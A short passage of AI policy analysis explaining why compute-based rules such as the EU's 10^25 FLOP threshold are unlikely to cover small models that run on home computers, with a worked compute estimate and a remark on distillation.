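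Rules based on training compute are unlikely to cover models that run on home computers. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a developer would have to train a 27-billion-parameter model on more than 60 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Distillation lets a small model gain ability from a larger one without repeating the larger one's training, so the small model can become much more capable while staying below the threshold.
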